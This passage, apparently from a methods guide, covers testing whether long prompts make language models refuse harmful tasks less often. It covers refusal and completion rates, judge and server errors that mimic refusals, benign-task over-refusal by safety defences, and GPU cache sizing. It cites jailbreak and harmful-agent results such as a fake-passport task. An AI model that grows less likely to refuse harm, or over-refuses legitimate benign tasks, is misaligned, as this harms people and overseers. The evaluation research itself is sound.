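Liu concedes from the last row that some forms of length do hurt, and that length effects remain possible in reasoning tasks. The 23-point loss shows that filler with almost no content can do serious damage. But the same amount of neutral text lowered the score by less than 2 points, so most of the damage came from something about whitespace, not the number of tokens. A model may handle long runs of blank space badly because they are rare in normal text. The whitespace problem also weakens the strongest result from Du and colleagues, because they used whitespace when they kept the evidence next to the question.

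Neither study placed 30,000 tokens of ordinary, unrelated prose before the evidence in a reasoning task, which is the comparison that would come closest to settling the question. Liu's visible neutral text on MMLU stops at about 4,000 tokens. The evidence so far shows that long inputs can make small models reason worse without any misleading content, but it does not establish that the token count is the cause. Neither study measured refusals.

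### When the added text competes

Text that competes with the relevant passage for attention can do much more damage than neutral filler of the same length. Under the attention formula, replacing a tenth of the filler in the earlier 1,000-token example with text that scores only 1 below the relevant passage cuts the passage's share of attention from 74% to 50%, because each of those 95 tokens weighs as much as 20 ordinary filler tokens. Replacing the rest of the filler lowers the share to 12.5%, so the first tenth accounts for about 40% of the total loss.

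Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, derived this curve and tested it on question answering. They kept the context length fixed and varied the proportion of hard distractors, which are passages on the subject of the question that don't contain the answer. At 128K tokens, accuracy dropped steeply as the proportion rose from zero to 10%, then levelled off. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, 58% of the total decline occurred within that range. They also found that removing distractors helped mainly by shortening the context, unless nearly all of them were removed. This gives some support to a length effect, although shortening the context also leaves the relevant text less diluted.

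Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts cause problems. In one experiment, the model had to find the best writing advice from a college classmate. The distractors included the best advice from a college professor and the worst advice from the classmate. One distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with input length. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. In a safety test, a careless judge could mistake a reply that no answer was found for a refusal.

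Chroma also found that the arrangement of irrelevant text matters. All 18 models did better when the filler essays' sentences were shuffled than when the essays were intact. Placing the target sentence at any of 11 positions made no notable difference, whereas position did matter in *LongGuard*, so the effect of position depends on the task.

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) used a matched control to measure how much of a decline comes from competition between similar passages. Phi-2, a small model, answered 52.5% of questions exactly right when it saw only the correct passage, and 24.5% when it also saw 19 similar ones. When the researchers swapped 15 of the 19 for unrelated passages of the same length from the same collection, the score rose to 30.5%. Competition from those 15 passages therefore accounts for 6 of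 the 28 points lost. The remaining 22 could come from the four similar passages left in place, from dilution or from length. With longer passages, a second model's exact-match score did not improve after the swap.

Liu reports far larger effects. Statements in the same format as the target, such as codes for other words, cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8K to 32K tokens. But some of these statements gave a different code for the same word, and nothing in the prompt marked which code was correct. At 32K tokens there were about 50 conflicting codes on average, so picking a code at random would be right about 2% of the time. Much of the loss therefore reflects the ambiguity of the question. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens with no conflicting code, accuracy stayed between 0.97 and 1.00.

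What counts as competition in a safety test is less obvious. Filler can be on the same subject without competing. The classifiers in *LongGuard* caught 2 to 4 points more unsafe texts when the Wikipedia filler was related to them than when it was random, perhaps because the related text kept mentioning the risky subject without offering a competing answer. For an agent, the closest competition is probably other instructions. This would fit Hadeliya and colleagues' finding that GPT-4.1-nano's harm score was lowest when the filler described other tasks.

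### Choosing and placing filler

No single filler isolates every cause, so an evaluator has to choose a comparison for each.

| Possible cause | Comparison | What can still interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two lengths with the same share of relevant text | Repeated text may change the response |
| Dilution | One length with fewer or more copies of the relevant text | Repeated text; copies closer to the answer |
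| Position or distance | One length, with the passage moved through the same filler | Position and distance change together |
| Competition | One length, with neutral passages swapped for similar ones | The similar passages may add information |

*LongGuard* repeats a passage until it fills the whole context, which is an extreme way to hold the passage's share constant. A milder version spreads copies of a request through neutral text. One copy of a 50-token request makes up 5% of a 1,000-token prompt, and 32 copies make up 5% of a 32,000-token prompt. In the one-head formula, the request receives 74% of attention in both cases. If refusals fall when the long prompt contains one copy but recover when it contains 32, dilution is the more likely cause. If they stay low with 32 copies, the evaluator should investigate length. A run with the 32 copies and no filler shows whether repetition alone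 changes the refusal rate.

To separate the effect of the request's position from that of its distance to the answer, the evaluator can run two sweeps. The first puts all the filler before the request, which keeps the distance fixed while the position changes. The second puts all the filler after the request, which keeps the position fixed while the distance grows. A decline that appears only in the second sweep suggests that distance is the cause.

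The evaluator also has to decide which passage is relevant. If a safety rule is in the system prompt and the filler comes between the rule and the request, both make up a smaller share of the context, but only the rule moves farther from the answer. The model may then break the rule because the rule has less influence on its output, even though it still processes the request correctly. The evaluator can test this explanation by moving the same filler in front of the rule, which keeps the rule and the request together.

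The safest choice of neutral text is ordinary prose on an unrelated subject, screened for harmful passages and instructions. Whitespace and masked filler are each unusual in their own way, and repetitive text can even cause refusals. When Chroma asked models to copy long runs of a single repeated word with one different word among them, GPT-4.1 declined 2.55% of the time, usually from about 2,500 words upward. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the time and sometimes gave copyright as the reason. The task was harmless, so a fill sweep using that kind of text could show a rise in refusals unrelated to the harmful request.

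Shortening a long prompt can also change its content as well as its length. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compares cutting the middle of the prompt with cutting only irrelevant text, using four long-context benchmarks, three Claude models and GPT-5.5. On two of the benchmarks, BABILong and GraphWalks, cutting the middle lowered every model's scores, mostly because it removed the answer. Cutting only irrelevant text did not lower scores on those two, and it raised the smaller Claude models' scores on BABILong when a quarter of the context remained. Evaluators who shorten real transcripts for the low end of a sweep should therefore check that the request, the rules and any tool results the task needs are still there.

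## Is the model less safe or only less capable?

A model completes a harmful task only if it accepts the task and then succeeds at it. A long context can make the model refuse less often, which raises the harmful completion rate, but it can also make the model worse at finishing tasks, which lowers that rate. A single safety score combines both effects, so it can improve even when the model refuses far less often.

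### Splitting the harmful completion rate

Let r be the refusal rate and c the completion rate among the trials the model does not refuse. Then

harmful completion rate = (1 − r) × c

| | Refusal rate r | Completion rate c | Harmful completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Long prompt | 20% | 30% | 24% |

With the long prompt, the model attempts 80% of harmful tasks instead of 50%, and it causes less harm only because it fails at most of them. The last column alone would therefore make the model look safer than it is. If better agent software brought c back to 80%, the harmful completion rate would be 64%.

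How much of the 16-point drop came from each change depends on the order of the calculation. If we apply the change in refusals first, it adds 24 points and the loss of ability removes 40. In the reverse order, the change in refusals adds 9 points and the loss of ability removes 25. Reporting r and c themselves avoids this problem.

*AgentHarm* reports a version of c called the non-refusal harm score, the average grade of the runs without a refusal. GPT-4o under a jailbreak refused 13.6% of tasks and averaged 84.2% on the rest. Multiplying 86.4% by 84.2% gives 72.7%, which is the published harm score. The match is not always exact, because an agent can earn partial credit before it refuses, as Hadeliya and colleagues point out. If p is the average grade of the refused runs,

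harm score = (1 − r) × c + r × p

The extra term matters most when refusals are common. Without a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of tasks and had a harm score of 13.5%. Dividing 13.5% by the 14.8% of tasks it accepted suggests c was 91%, well above the 81.9% measured under the jailbreak. But an average grade of only 1.6% on the refused runs would explain the whole difference. Evaluators should therefore calculate c from the individual runs, not from published averages.

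The value of c can also change because the model accepts different tasks at different prompt lengths. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 50% success rate. If the model refuses all the hard tasks with a short prompt and none with a long one, c falls from 90% to 70% even though the model's ability has not changed. Comparing c only on tasks that the model accepts at both lengths removes this effect, provided enough of them remain.

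The formula also gives an estimate of how much ability GPT-4.1-nano lost with 200,000 tokens of filler. Its refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, so the share of tasks it accepted fell to 0.63 of its starting value, while its harm score fell to about a third. If refused runs earned almost nothing, c must have fallen to about 0.53 of its starting value, since 0.63 × 0.53 is about a third. This roughly matches the halving of its score on harmless tasks, though the match is only approximate because the figures are rounded and the harmless score also includes some refusals.

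### Seven outcomes to record

Many of the results that long prompts produce are neither "refused" nor "harmful", so an evaluator needs at least seven outcome labels.

| Outcome | What happened | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate refusal | The model declined before calling any tool | Counts toward r |
| Refusal after acting | The model called at least one tool, then declined | Counts toward r, with the completed steps listed |
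| Completed harm | The model met the task's criteria | Counts toward c |
| Failed attempt | The model tried and did not succeed | Lowers c |
| Incoherent output | The answer had no usable relation to the task | Lowers c |
| Truncated output | The answer hit a token limit before its outcome was clear | Unknown |
| Server error | The model never produced an answer | Left out |

The last two rows need checks outside the text of the answer. The evaluator checks the server's status first, then the stop reason, then has a judge assess the content. A run that hits the token limit still counts as a refusal if the model had already clearly refused, and as a completed harm if an agent had already sent the harmful email.

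Suppose 100 trials at one length produce 20 immediate refusals, 5 later refusals, 30 completed harms, 15 failed attempts, 10 incoherent outputs, 8 truncated outputs and 12 server errors. Over all 100 trials, the refusal rate is 25% and the harmful completion rate is 30%. Excluding the server errors, they are 28% and 34%. If all 8 truncated outputs would have ended in harm, the harmful completion rate, still excluding server errors, would be 43%. Publishing the range from 34% to 43% shows how much the truncated outputs could matter.

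Failed attempts need a closer look because some are effectively refusals. In *AgentHarm*, GPT-4o sometimes accepted a task and then wrote a post discouraging self-harm when the user had asked for one encouraging it. A rubric counts this as a failure, though the model may have been able to do what the user asked. GPT-3.5 Turbo instead failed by inventing arguments for its tools, or by calling several tools at once when one needed another's result. Both kinds of failure lower c, but only GPT-3.5 Turbo's show a lack of ability.

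### Matched benign tasks

A matched benign task is a harmless version of a harmful task, with similar tools and steps. In one harmful task from *AgentHarm*, the agent is asked to find someone on the dark web who makes fake passports and email them an order. In the benign version, it is asked to find the official consular website and email a report of a lost passport. If added text makes the agent worse at searching, reading pages and sending email, its scores on both tasks should fall.

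*AgentHarm* compared harmful tasks with their benign versions to check whether jailbreaks made agents less capable. The jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82% on the benign ones, so the jailbreak had barely reduced its capability. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%, respectively. The same comparison works in a fill sweep if the evaluator adds the same filler to both versions.

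Evaluations have to count refusals on the benign tasks too. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports a refusal rate and a non-refusal score for each set. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) added several safety defences to agents and found that all of them increased refusals of benign tasks. Scores on attempted tasks fell less than overall scores, which means that much of the apparent loss of ability came from unnecessary refusals.

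| Harmful tasks as the prompt grows | Benign tasks | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals fall, c holds | No change | The model is less safe |
| Refusals hold, c falls | Completion falls by a similar proportion | The model is less capable |
| Refusals fall, c falls | Completion falls | Both; low harm depends on the model's failures |
| Refusals rise | No change | The model is more cautious about harm |
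| Refusals rise | Refusals rise too | Something other than harm triggers them |
| Refusals hold, c falls | No change | Disguised refusals, or harmful tasks that are harder than their pairs |

The harmful and benign tasks are never perfectly matched, so the change in each set's scores as context grows is more informative than the gap between the sets at one length. Both sets also have to be tested at the same lengths. Hadeliya and colleagues tested GPT-5 on benign tasks only up to 10,000 tokens of filler, partly because of cost. Its harm score fell slightly at greater lengths, but without benign results there, we can't tell whether its ability fell as well.

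Some researchers combine the two sets into a single number. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* defines one as the harmonic mean of the benign score B and one minus the harm score H:

combined score = 2B(1 − H) / (B + 1 − H)

The combined score penalises an agent that is safe only because it does nothing, but it is much less useful for detecting a loss of refusals. If the benign score for the long prompt in the first example is 30%, equal to c, the combined score is 0.43. It would have been 0.44 if refusals had stayed at 50% instead of falling to 20%, and an evaluator could easily mistake that difference for noise.

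### How much context can the model use?

Benign tasks show that ability has fallen but not which ability, and shorter tests can help identify which. A model's effective context is the longest tested length at which it still meets a stated score on a stated task. Verma measured it for Qwen3-8B on three kinds of task, with 30 trials at each length.

| Prompt length | Finding four planted strings | Finding the most common words | Tracking a variable through six steps |
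|---|---|---|---|
| 2k tokens | 30/30 | 29/30 | 30/30 |
| 16k tokens | 30/30 | 29/30 | 9/30 |
| 28k tokens | 30/30 | 27/30 | 10/30 |

With a required score of 85%, the model's effective context is at least 28k tokens for finding strings and for finding common words. For six-step tracking, it is between 2k and 16k. Verma left out the 8k tracking result because two records of it differed, so the test can't narrow that range. Raising the required score to 95% shortens the effective context for finding common words, since the model then passes at 16k but fails at 28k.

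Larger models in this family also did better, though they differ from the smaller ones in more than size. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored 30/30 on the tracking task at every length in the table. A perfect score doesn't rule out occasional failures, since a model with a true success rate of about 90% would score 30/30 one time in twenty.

Qwen3-8B failed two-thirds of the variable-tracking trials at 28k tokens, a length at which it would have passed a retrieval test. Retrieval takes one successful lookup of a planted string, but tracking a variable requires the model to use the result of each step in the next. The chance of success therefore falls with each step, as it does when constraints accumulate over a conversation. If six independent steps each succeed 82% of the time, all six succeed only 30% of the time.

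Agent tasks are more like the chain, because a later tool call often needs something from an earlier one. *AgentHarm* tasks use between two and eight tools. In the fake-passport task, the agent has to search for a site's address and open the site to look for a contact before it can send the email. If Qwen3-8B completed fewer such tasks at 16k tokens, a perfect retrieval score would not rule out lost ability as the cause.

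The probe can also be faulty. In an early version of Verma's retrieval test, the model found every string in 25% of trials with four strings and in 85% of trials with eight, although more strings should not make the task easier. Verma traced the result to the placement software, which put more of the strings near the end of the prompt when there were eight. Verma then replaced the test with one that used fixed positions.

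### When the server's failure looks like the model's

When a server rejects a request, the resulting record can look like a decision by the model. Tang and Zheng (2026) found this in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, while testing how reliably small local models produce valid tool calls. Their version of Ollama checked whether each model's template supported tools, and it rejected requests for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 with an HTTP 400 error before the model ran.

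When a request failed at the server, the testing software retried, gave up, and saved a message such as "Failed to get response after multiple retries" as the assistant's reply, without recording the type of error. An analysis of the saved conversations would therefore count a turn without a tool call and give both models a success rate of 0%. The correct result was "undefined", because every request had failed. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in ordinary prompt text instead, Phi-3 produced valid calls at an average rate of 38% per run, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 made a valid call on every turn it answered.

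The same request produced different results on other engines. llama.cpp ran the model files that Ollama had rejected. vLLM rejected the request until Tang and Zheng changed its launch options, and SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as plain text. Tang and Zheng tested particular versions and small models, and none of the tasks were harmful.

In a context-length sweep, errors recorded as harmless answers would be worse than a constant score of zero because they can become more common as prompts get longer, as vLLM's rejections of over-long prompts do. Suppose a model would complete 40% of harmful tasks at every length, but the server rejects a quarter of the longest prompts. If the software records those rejections as harmless answers, the harmful completion rate appears to fall from 40% to 30% at the longest length.

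Parsers, the programs that extract tool calls or answers from text, can produce the same illusion. Verma tested one reasoning model that wrote its tool calls in a format the standard parser could not read. The parser missed most of the calls, so the model appeared to correctly avoid calling a tool in 97.5% of cases where no tool was appropriate. Verma excluded the model from the comparison. In a safety test, the same fault could make a harmful agent look restrained. For plain answers, changing the extraction rule raised Qwen3-8B's measured accuracy on one fixed set of mathematics outputs from 54.6% to 90.4%.

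Averaging over turns instead of runs can also distort an agent's results. Tang and Zheng's smallest Qwen model made valid calls on 85% of turns, but its average per run was 34%. One run, in which it repeated valid calls for 41 turns, accounted for most of the total. If an agent starts to loop at long context lengths, its refusal rate per turn could change for the same reason.

### Can the judge read the transcript?

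Suppose a judge model reads the whole transcript, filler included, and the true harmful completion rate is 40% at every length. If the judge catches 95% of harmful answers in short transcripts and 75% in long ones, and raises no false alarms, the measured rate falls from 38% to 30%. The safety classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested in *LongGuard* lost far more recall than this hypothetical judge.

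Results for general-purpose judges are less uniform. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared model judgments with expert ones on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. Across all models and settings, the judges agreed with the experts 56% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from a random choice between two outputs. Accuracy fell with length on three of the six datasets. On the others, it peaked among shorter outputs, rose for some judges, or followed no clear pattern.

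Most of these tasks involved judging the quality of reports and stories, which is harder than judging whether an agent sent an email. When the judge had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning reached the correct answer, giving it a reference answer raised accuracy from 55% to 82%. This favours narrow questions with explicit criteria. Some judges in the study returned no score, either because the input exceeded their context window or because they refused to grade material about criminal law. Safety evaluators should expect both problems and record them as judge failures, not as safe answers.

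Longer transcripts can also help a judge. *ObjexMT* (2025) tested whether six models could work out a user's hidden aim from a jailbreak conversation. All six did better on longer conversations, perhaps because the user had revealed more. But the longest group began at 4,000 characters, roughly 1,000 tokens, and the conversations came from three datasets of very different difficulty. The result is weak evidence of how well a judge would perform when it has to read 100,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

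*BabelJudge* (2026) describes further errors to test for when a judge scores agents. The judge may prefer the longer of two runs even if the extra steps add nothing, or overlook a call to a tool that does not exist. It may also miss wrong arguments in a call, and so could count a failed attempt as completed.

The simplest remedy is to grade without the filler, as Hadeliya and colleagues did. The judge should see the request, any rule that applies, the model's messages and its tool calls, laid out the same way at every context length. *AgentHarm* narrows the judge's work further. In the passport task, ordinary code checks which tools the agent called, in what order, and which address it emailed. The judge reads only the email and decides whether it orders the passport.

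Removing text is harder when the context is a real history, because an earlier message may have authorised or forbidden the action. In that case, the evaluator can extract the relevant instructions and show them beside the action. To detect refusals, the judge must also read everything the agent wrote, since an agent can refuse late in a run. Checking each message separately keeps the inputs short, but if the judge has a 1% false-alarm rate per message and its errors are independent, it would wrongly mark about 39% of 50-message runs without a refusal as refused.

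Hand-labelled answers can be used to measure an evaluator's remaining error. Lu and colleagues checked their evaluator, a group of models working together, on 500 labelled samples from *LongSafety* and found 92% accuracy. Removing the model that summarised the long document lowered accuracy by two points. A single accuracy figure can still miss changes with prompt length, so an evaluator used in a sweep needs to be tested on labelled samples from the shortest and longest prompts. Having the evaluator grade the same answers with and without the filler is a check that takes less work. If the labels differ, the filler has affected the evaluator, whether or not it also affected the model being tested.

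## How much context fits on a consumer GPU?

A graphics card must hold the model's weights, the KV cache and some working memory, which together limit the context length an evaluator can test. On a 12 GB card, Qwen3-8B with its weights compressed to about 4 bits each has room for roughly 42,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B is larger but has room for about 162,000, because three-quarters of its layers store nothing per token. With models like that, processing time can limit a sweep long before memory does.

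### Calculating the size of the cache

For a standard model, the size of the KV cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens × sequences

The factor of 2 covers the key vector and the value vector. Every layer has several key-value heads, and each head stores its own pair of vectors for each token. The head dimension is the number of numerical entries in each vector. A 16-bit entry takes 2 bytes, so an 8-bit cache would be half the size. The last factor is the number of requests the engine holds at once.

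If the engine reserves the whole cache when it starts, "tokens" means the configured window, not the filled length. A setting sweep, which raises the configured window while keeping the prompt the same, therefore needs more memory at every step.

Grouped-query attention makes the cache smaller by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. According to Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the model, Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each set. Its head dimension is 128, which gives

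2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes = 144 KiB per token

At 32,768 tokens, the cache takes 4.5 GiB. If each query head had its own keys and values, it would take 18 GiB.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and the same number and size of key-value heads, so it needs 128 KiB per token. At its full trained length of 131,072 tokens, one sequence takes 16 GiB, the entire memory of a 16 GB card. (Manufacturers label cards in GB, but a 16 GB card holds about 16 GiB. One GiB is 1.07 GB.)

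A measurement by Verma supports the formula. On an H100, a data-centre card with 80 GB of memory, vLLM reported room for 221,056 tokens of Qwen3-8B when limited to 60% of that memory. At 144 KiB per token, the cache takes 30.4 GiB. The 16-bit weights take another 15.3 GiB, which leaves about 2 GiB of the 48 GiB allowance for everything else. Verma advises using the figure the engine reports after it starts, because the formula leaves out details such as how the engine divides the cache into blocks.

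### Sliding-window and hybrid models

Some newer models don't store every token in every layer. In a sliding-window layer, each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so the engine can delete older keys and values. Global layers keep every token. Google's open model Gemma 4 12B has 48 layers and a sliding window of 1,024 tokens, according to *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's model card for the whole family. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a ratio of five sliding-window layers to one global layer, so 40 of the 48 layers use a sliding window and 8 are global.

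The number of heads also differs between the layers. leok7v, in *gemma 4 12b it qat*, a repackaged version of the model, lists 8 key-value heads of dimension 256 in the sliding-window layers and one of dimension 512 in the global layers. At 16 bits, the two parts of the cache are:

- sliding-window layers: 2 × 40 × 8 × 256 × 2 bytes × 1,024 tokens = 320 MiB, however long the prompt is beyond 1,024 tokens
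- global layers: 2 × 8 × 1 × 512 × 2 bytes = 16 KiB for every token

A prompt of 32,768 tokens therefore needs about 0.8 GiB. An engine that kept all tokens in all 48 layers would need 10.5 GiB, so the saving depends on the engine deleting the old entries.

Gemma's global layers also reuse keys as values. The calculation above counts keys and values separately, so for 32k tokens with an 8-bit cache it would give 0.41 GiB rather than the 0.28 GB the Gemma Team lists. An engine that stores the shared numbers only once needs less memory than the tables below assume.

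Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid model, which combines ordinary attention with layers that use a different mechanism. In Qwen's configuration file, every fourth of its 32 layers uses full attention, with 4 key-value heads of dimension 256. Those eight layers need

2 × 8 × 4 × 256 × 2 bytes = 32 KiB per token

The other 24 layers use linear attention. Each keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updates it with every token. PAIML's *Qwen3.5 Hybrid Attention Architecture* describes this summary as one matrix for each value head. With 32 heads per layer, 128 by 128 matrices and 4 bytes per matrix entry, the summaries for all 24 layers take up 48 MiB, whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 100,000.

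| Cache for one sequence at 16 bits | Each extra token | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 KiB | 0.5 GiB | 4.0 GiB | 16.0 GiB |
| Qwen3-8B | 144 KiB | 0.6 GiB | 4.5 GiB | 18.0 GiB |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 KiB | 0.2 GiB | 1.0 GiB | 4.0 GiB |
| Gemma 4 12B, beyond 1,024 tokens | 16 KiB | 0.4 GiB | 0.8 GiB | 2.3 GiB |

Verma also loaded Qwen3.5-9B on the H100 with the same vLLM version and memory limit, and the engine reported room for 841,632 tokens. That is 3.8 times the capacity for Qwen3-8B, compared with the 4.5 times expected from the per-token sizes alone. The hybrid's weights are about 2.7 GiB larger, which explains over half of the shortfall in cache space. Working memory may account for the rest.

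A sweep result from one of these designs may not carry over to another. In Gemma 4, the newest token can attend directly to a safety rule 5,000 tokens back only in the eight global layers. In Qwen3.5, 24 of the 32 layers have access to the rule only through a fixed-size summary. These differences don't show that either model will ignore the rule.

### What fits on each card

The calculation for Qwen3-8B on a 12 GB card, with 4-bit weights and a 16-bit cache, is:

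| Step | Memory |
|---|---|
| Card | 12.0 GiB |
| Minus working memory, display and other programs | −1.5 GiB |
| Minus weights | −4.7 GiB |
| Left for the cache | 5.8 GiB |
| Divided by 144 KiB per token | about 42,200 tokens |

The 1.5 GiB allowance is an assumption. An evaluator can replace it with a measured value by loading the model with a small context window and subtracting the size of the weights and cache from the memory in use.

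Llama 3.1 8B takes about 4.6 GiB in a common 4-bit format, and the 4-bit figures for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B are estimates scaled up from that. The Gemma Team lists 7.65 GB, or 7.1 GiB, for Gemma 4 12B. The 16-bit figures for the Qwen models are the sizes of their published files, 16.4 GB for Qwen3-8B and 19.3 GB for Qwen3.5-9B. Context lengths in the table are rounded down to the nearest thousand tokens and capped at the longest length each developer lists.

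| Model and weights | Weights | 8 GB | 12 GB | 16 GB | 24 GB | 32 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | 4.6 GiB | 15,000 | 48,000 | 81,000 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4-bit | 4.7 GiB | 13,000 | 42,000 | 71,000 | 129,000 | 131,072 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 5.5 GiB | 31,000 | 162,000 | 262,144 | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| Gemma 4 12B, 4-bit | 7.1 GiB | No room | 202,000 | 262,144 | 262,144 | 262,144 |
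| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | 15.0 GiB | No room | No room | No room | 61,000 | 126,000 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16-bit | 15.3 GiB | No room | No room | No room | 52,000 | 110,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 16-bit | 18.0 GiB | No room | No room | No room | 145,000 | 262,144 |
| Gemma 4 12B, 16-bit | 22.4 GiB | No room | No room | No room | No room | 262,144 |

The 8 GB column is the least certain. If working memory took 0.5 GiB more than estimated, Qwen3-8B's window would shrink by about 3,600 tokens, more than a quarter of its length. The same error on a 24 GB card would shrink the window by less than 3%.

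A context window that fits in memory may still be unsuitable for a sweep. Qwen lists Qwen3-8B's native length as 32,768 tokens, or 131,072 with YaRN, the position-scaling method described earlier. A 12 GB card can hold more than the native length, but an evaluator would have to turn on YaRN to go past it, and keep the same scaling in every run. For Gemma 4 12B, vLLM's *gemma 4 12B it* sets the window to 131,072, the value in the model's configuration file, while Google's model card lists 256K, so the smaller figure is the safer limit for a sweep.

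Mixture-of-experts models need more memory than their names may suggest. They use only some of their weights for each token, but the engine normally keeps all of them loaded. Gemma 4 26B-A4B uses 3.8 billion parameters per token but takes 16.2 GB at 4 bits, which leaves too little working memory on a 16 GB card.

### Running several requests at once

An evaluator can finish a sweep sooner by sending several prompts at once, but each request needs its own cache. With Qwen3-8B, the cache for one sequence of 32,768 tokens takes 4.5 GiB, so four take 18 GiB.

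Engines differ in how they allocate context to parallel sequences. llama.cpp's 2024 code divides the window among them, so a server with a window of 32,768 tokens and four sequences gives each one 8,192. The cache stays at 4.5 GiB, but a 10,000-token prompt no longer fits. If someone raises the number of parallel sequences to save time, the server could start to return errors for the longest prompts or drop their system prompts. The evaluator should check the limit for each sequence in the server's startup log.

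Ollama's context-length guide does not cover parallel requests. To test whether a given release divides the window among them, an evaluator can set the window to 8,192 tokens, allow four parallel requests and send four 3,000-token prompts together. If Ollama divides the window, each request gets 2,048 tokens, and `prompt_eval_count` will be well below 3,000. If the count is 3,000 for all four, each request has enough room, and the evaluator should check that the total memory use still fits on the card.

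vLLM applies its window to each request and lets all requests draw on a shared pool of cache blocks. Verma reports a pool of 245,088 tokens for Qwen3-14B on an H100, enough for 119 sequences of 2,048 tokens but only 7 of 32,768. When the pool is full, the engine may make requests wait, or drop one request's cache and compute it again later. Neither removes text from the prompt, but both make the run slower and change the batch size, which can change the rounding.

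### What happens past the limit

Some engines won't start if the cache doesn't fit. Verma's first attempt to run Qwen3-32B in vLLM with a 32k-token window failed, and vLLM estimated that it had room for about 12,208 tokens. vLLM started after Verma reduced the window to 30k and let it use 92% of the card's memory. The estimate therefore reflected the initial settings, not the hardware's limit. At 16 bits, this model's weights alone take more than 60 GB, about twice the memory of the largest consumer card in the table.

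An engine can also keep some of the model's layers in main memory and run them on the CPU. In llama.cpp, the `-ngl` option sets how many layers go on the GPU. Moving the 4-bit weights of 6 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers off the GPU frees about 0.8 GiB, and moving those layers' share of a 32,768-token cache frees another 0.75 GiB. Ollama recommends avoiding this split for best performance, and the `PROCESSOR` column of `ollama ps` shows whether it has happened. An evaluator should record that column for each context window size, because a larger window can move layers to the CPU and change the rounding even if the prompt stays the same.

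The graphics driver can also move data into main memory without an error, which can slow processing severely. In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 127* (2026), an unreviewed set of tests on a laptop with a 12 GB RTX 4080, Qwen2.5-1.5B run with Hugging Face's transformers library took about 5 seconds to process 8,192 tokens and 8.9 minutes to process 16,384. Based on the growth at shorter lengths, the longer prompt should have taken only about 15 to 17 seconds. At 32,768 tokens, the model ran out of memory.

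This model's KV cache takes less than half a GiB at 16,384 tokens, so it was not the main reason the model ran out of memory. Across the models Banterhearts tested in transformers, memory grew by 0.75 to 1.16 MB per token, 20 to 95 times the cache's size per token. The report attributes the rest to attention workspace and other overhead. The 1.5 GiB allowance in the calculation above suits engines that process attention in small pieces and never store the full table of attention scores, but it would be far too small for a setup like this one.

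Very slow runs can also distort a safety result. If the evaluation software times out after five minutes, the 16,384-token prompt above produces no answer. The evaluator should log this as a server error and check for a sudden jump in processing time between two prompt lengths.

### Processing time

Before it can write the first token of an answer, the model has to process the entire prompt. Part of this work grows in proportion to the prompt, because every token passes through the same weights. The attention part grows with the square of the length, because every token is compared with all the tokens before it. For a standard model with P parameters and a prompt of T tokens, the number of arithmetic operations is roughly

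2 × P × T + 2 × layers × query heads × head dimension × T²

In Qwen3-8B, the linear and squared terms are equal at about 56,000 tokens. The squared term depends on the number of query heads, so grouped-query attention saves memory without reducing this computation. In Qwen3.5-9B, only eight of the 32 layers contribute to the squared term.

Suppose a card processes a 4,096-token prompt with Qwen3-8B in 2 seconds. A sweep of *AgentHarm*'s 44 harmful tasks and their benign versions, with three seeds each, has 264 trials per length. If time grows in proportion to the number of operations, and each trial processes one prompt, the sweep would take this long:

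| Prompt length | Operations, relative to 4,096 tokens | Time per prompt | Time for 264 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 2 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 16,384 | 4.8 | 10 seconds | 42 minutes |
| 32,768 | 12 | 24 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| 131,072 | 100 | 200 seconds | 15 hours |

The last row fits in memory on a 32 GB card with 4-bit weights, but it takes about 100 times as long as the first. Agents take even longer because they call the model several times per trial. With five calls per trial and no reuse of the cache between them, the 15 hours become about three days. Reusing the cache avoids most of that work but can change the text of some answers, so the cache setting should stay the same at every length.

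Actual processing time can grow more slowly or more quickly than this estimate, depending on the engine. In the transformers tests by Banterhearts, it grew with the prompt length raised to a power of 1.58 to 1.78 while everything fitted on the card, so doubling the prompt multiplied the time by about 3 to 3.5. The tests used small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, so attention made up a larger part of the work than it would in Qwen3-8B.

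Published speeds can be misleading if the engine had already cached the prompt. Banterhearts reports that Ollama processed even 32,768 tokens in less than a second and concludes that Ollama removes the squared growth. But the test repeated the same prompt, and the first run was often much slower than the others, which suggests that later runs reused the cache.

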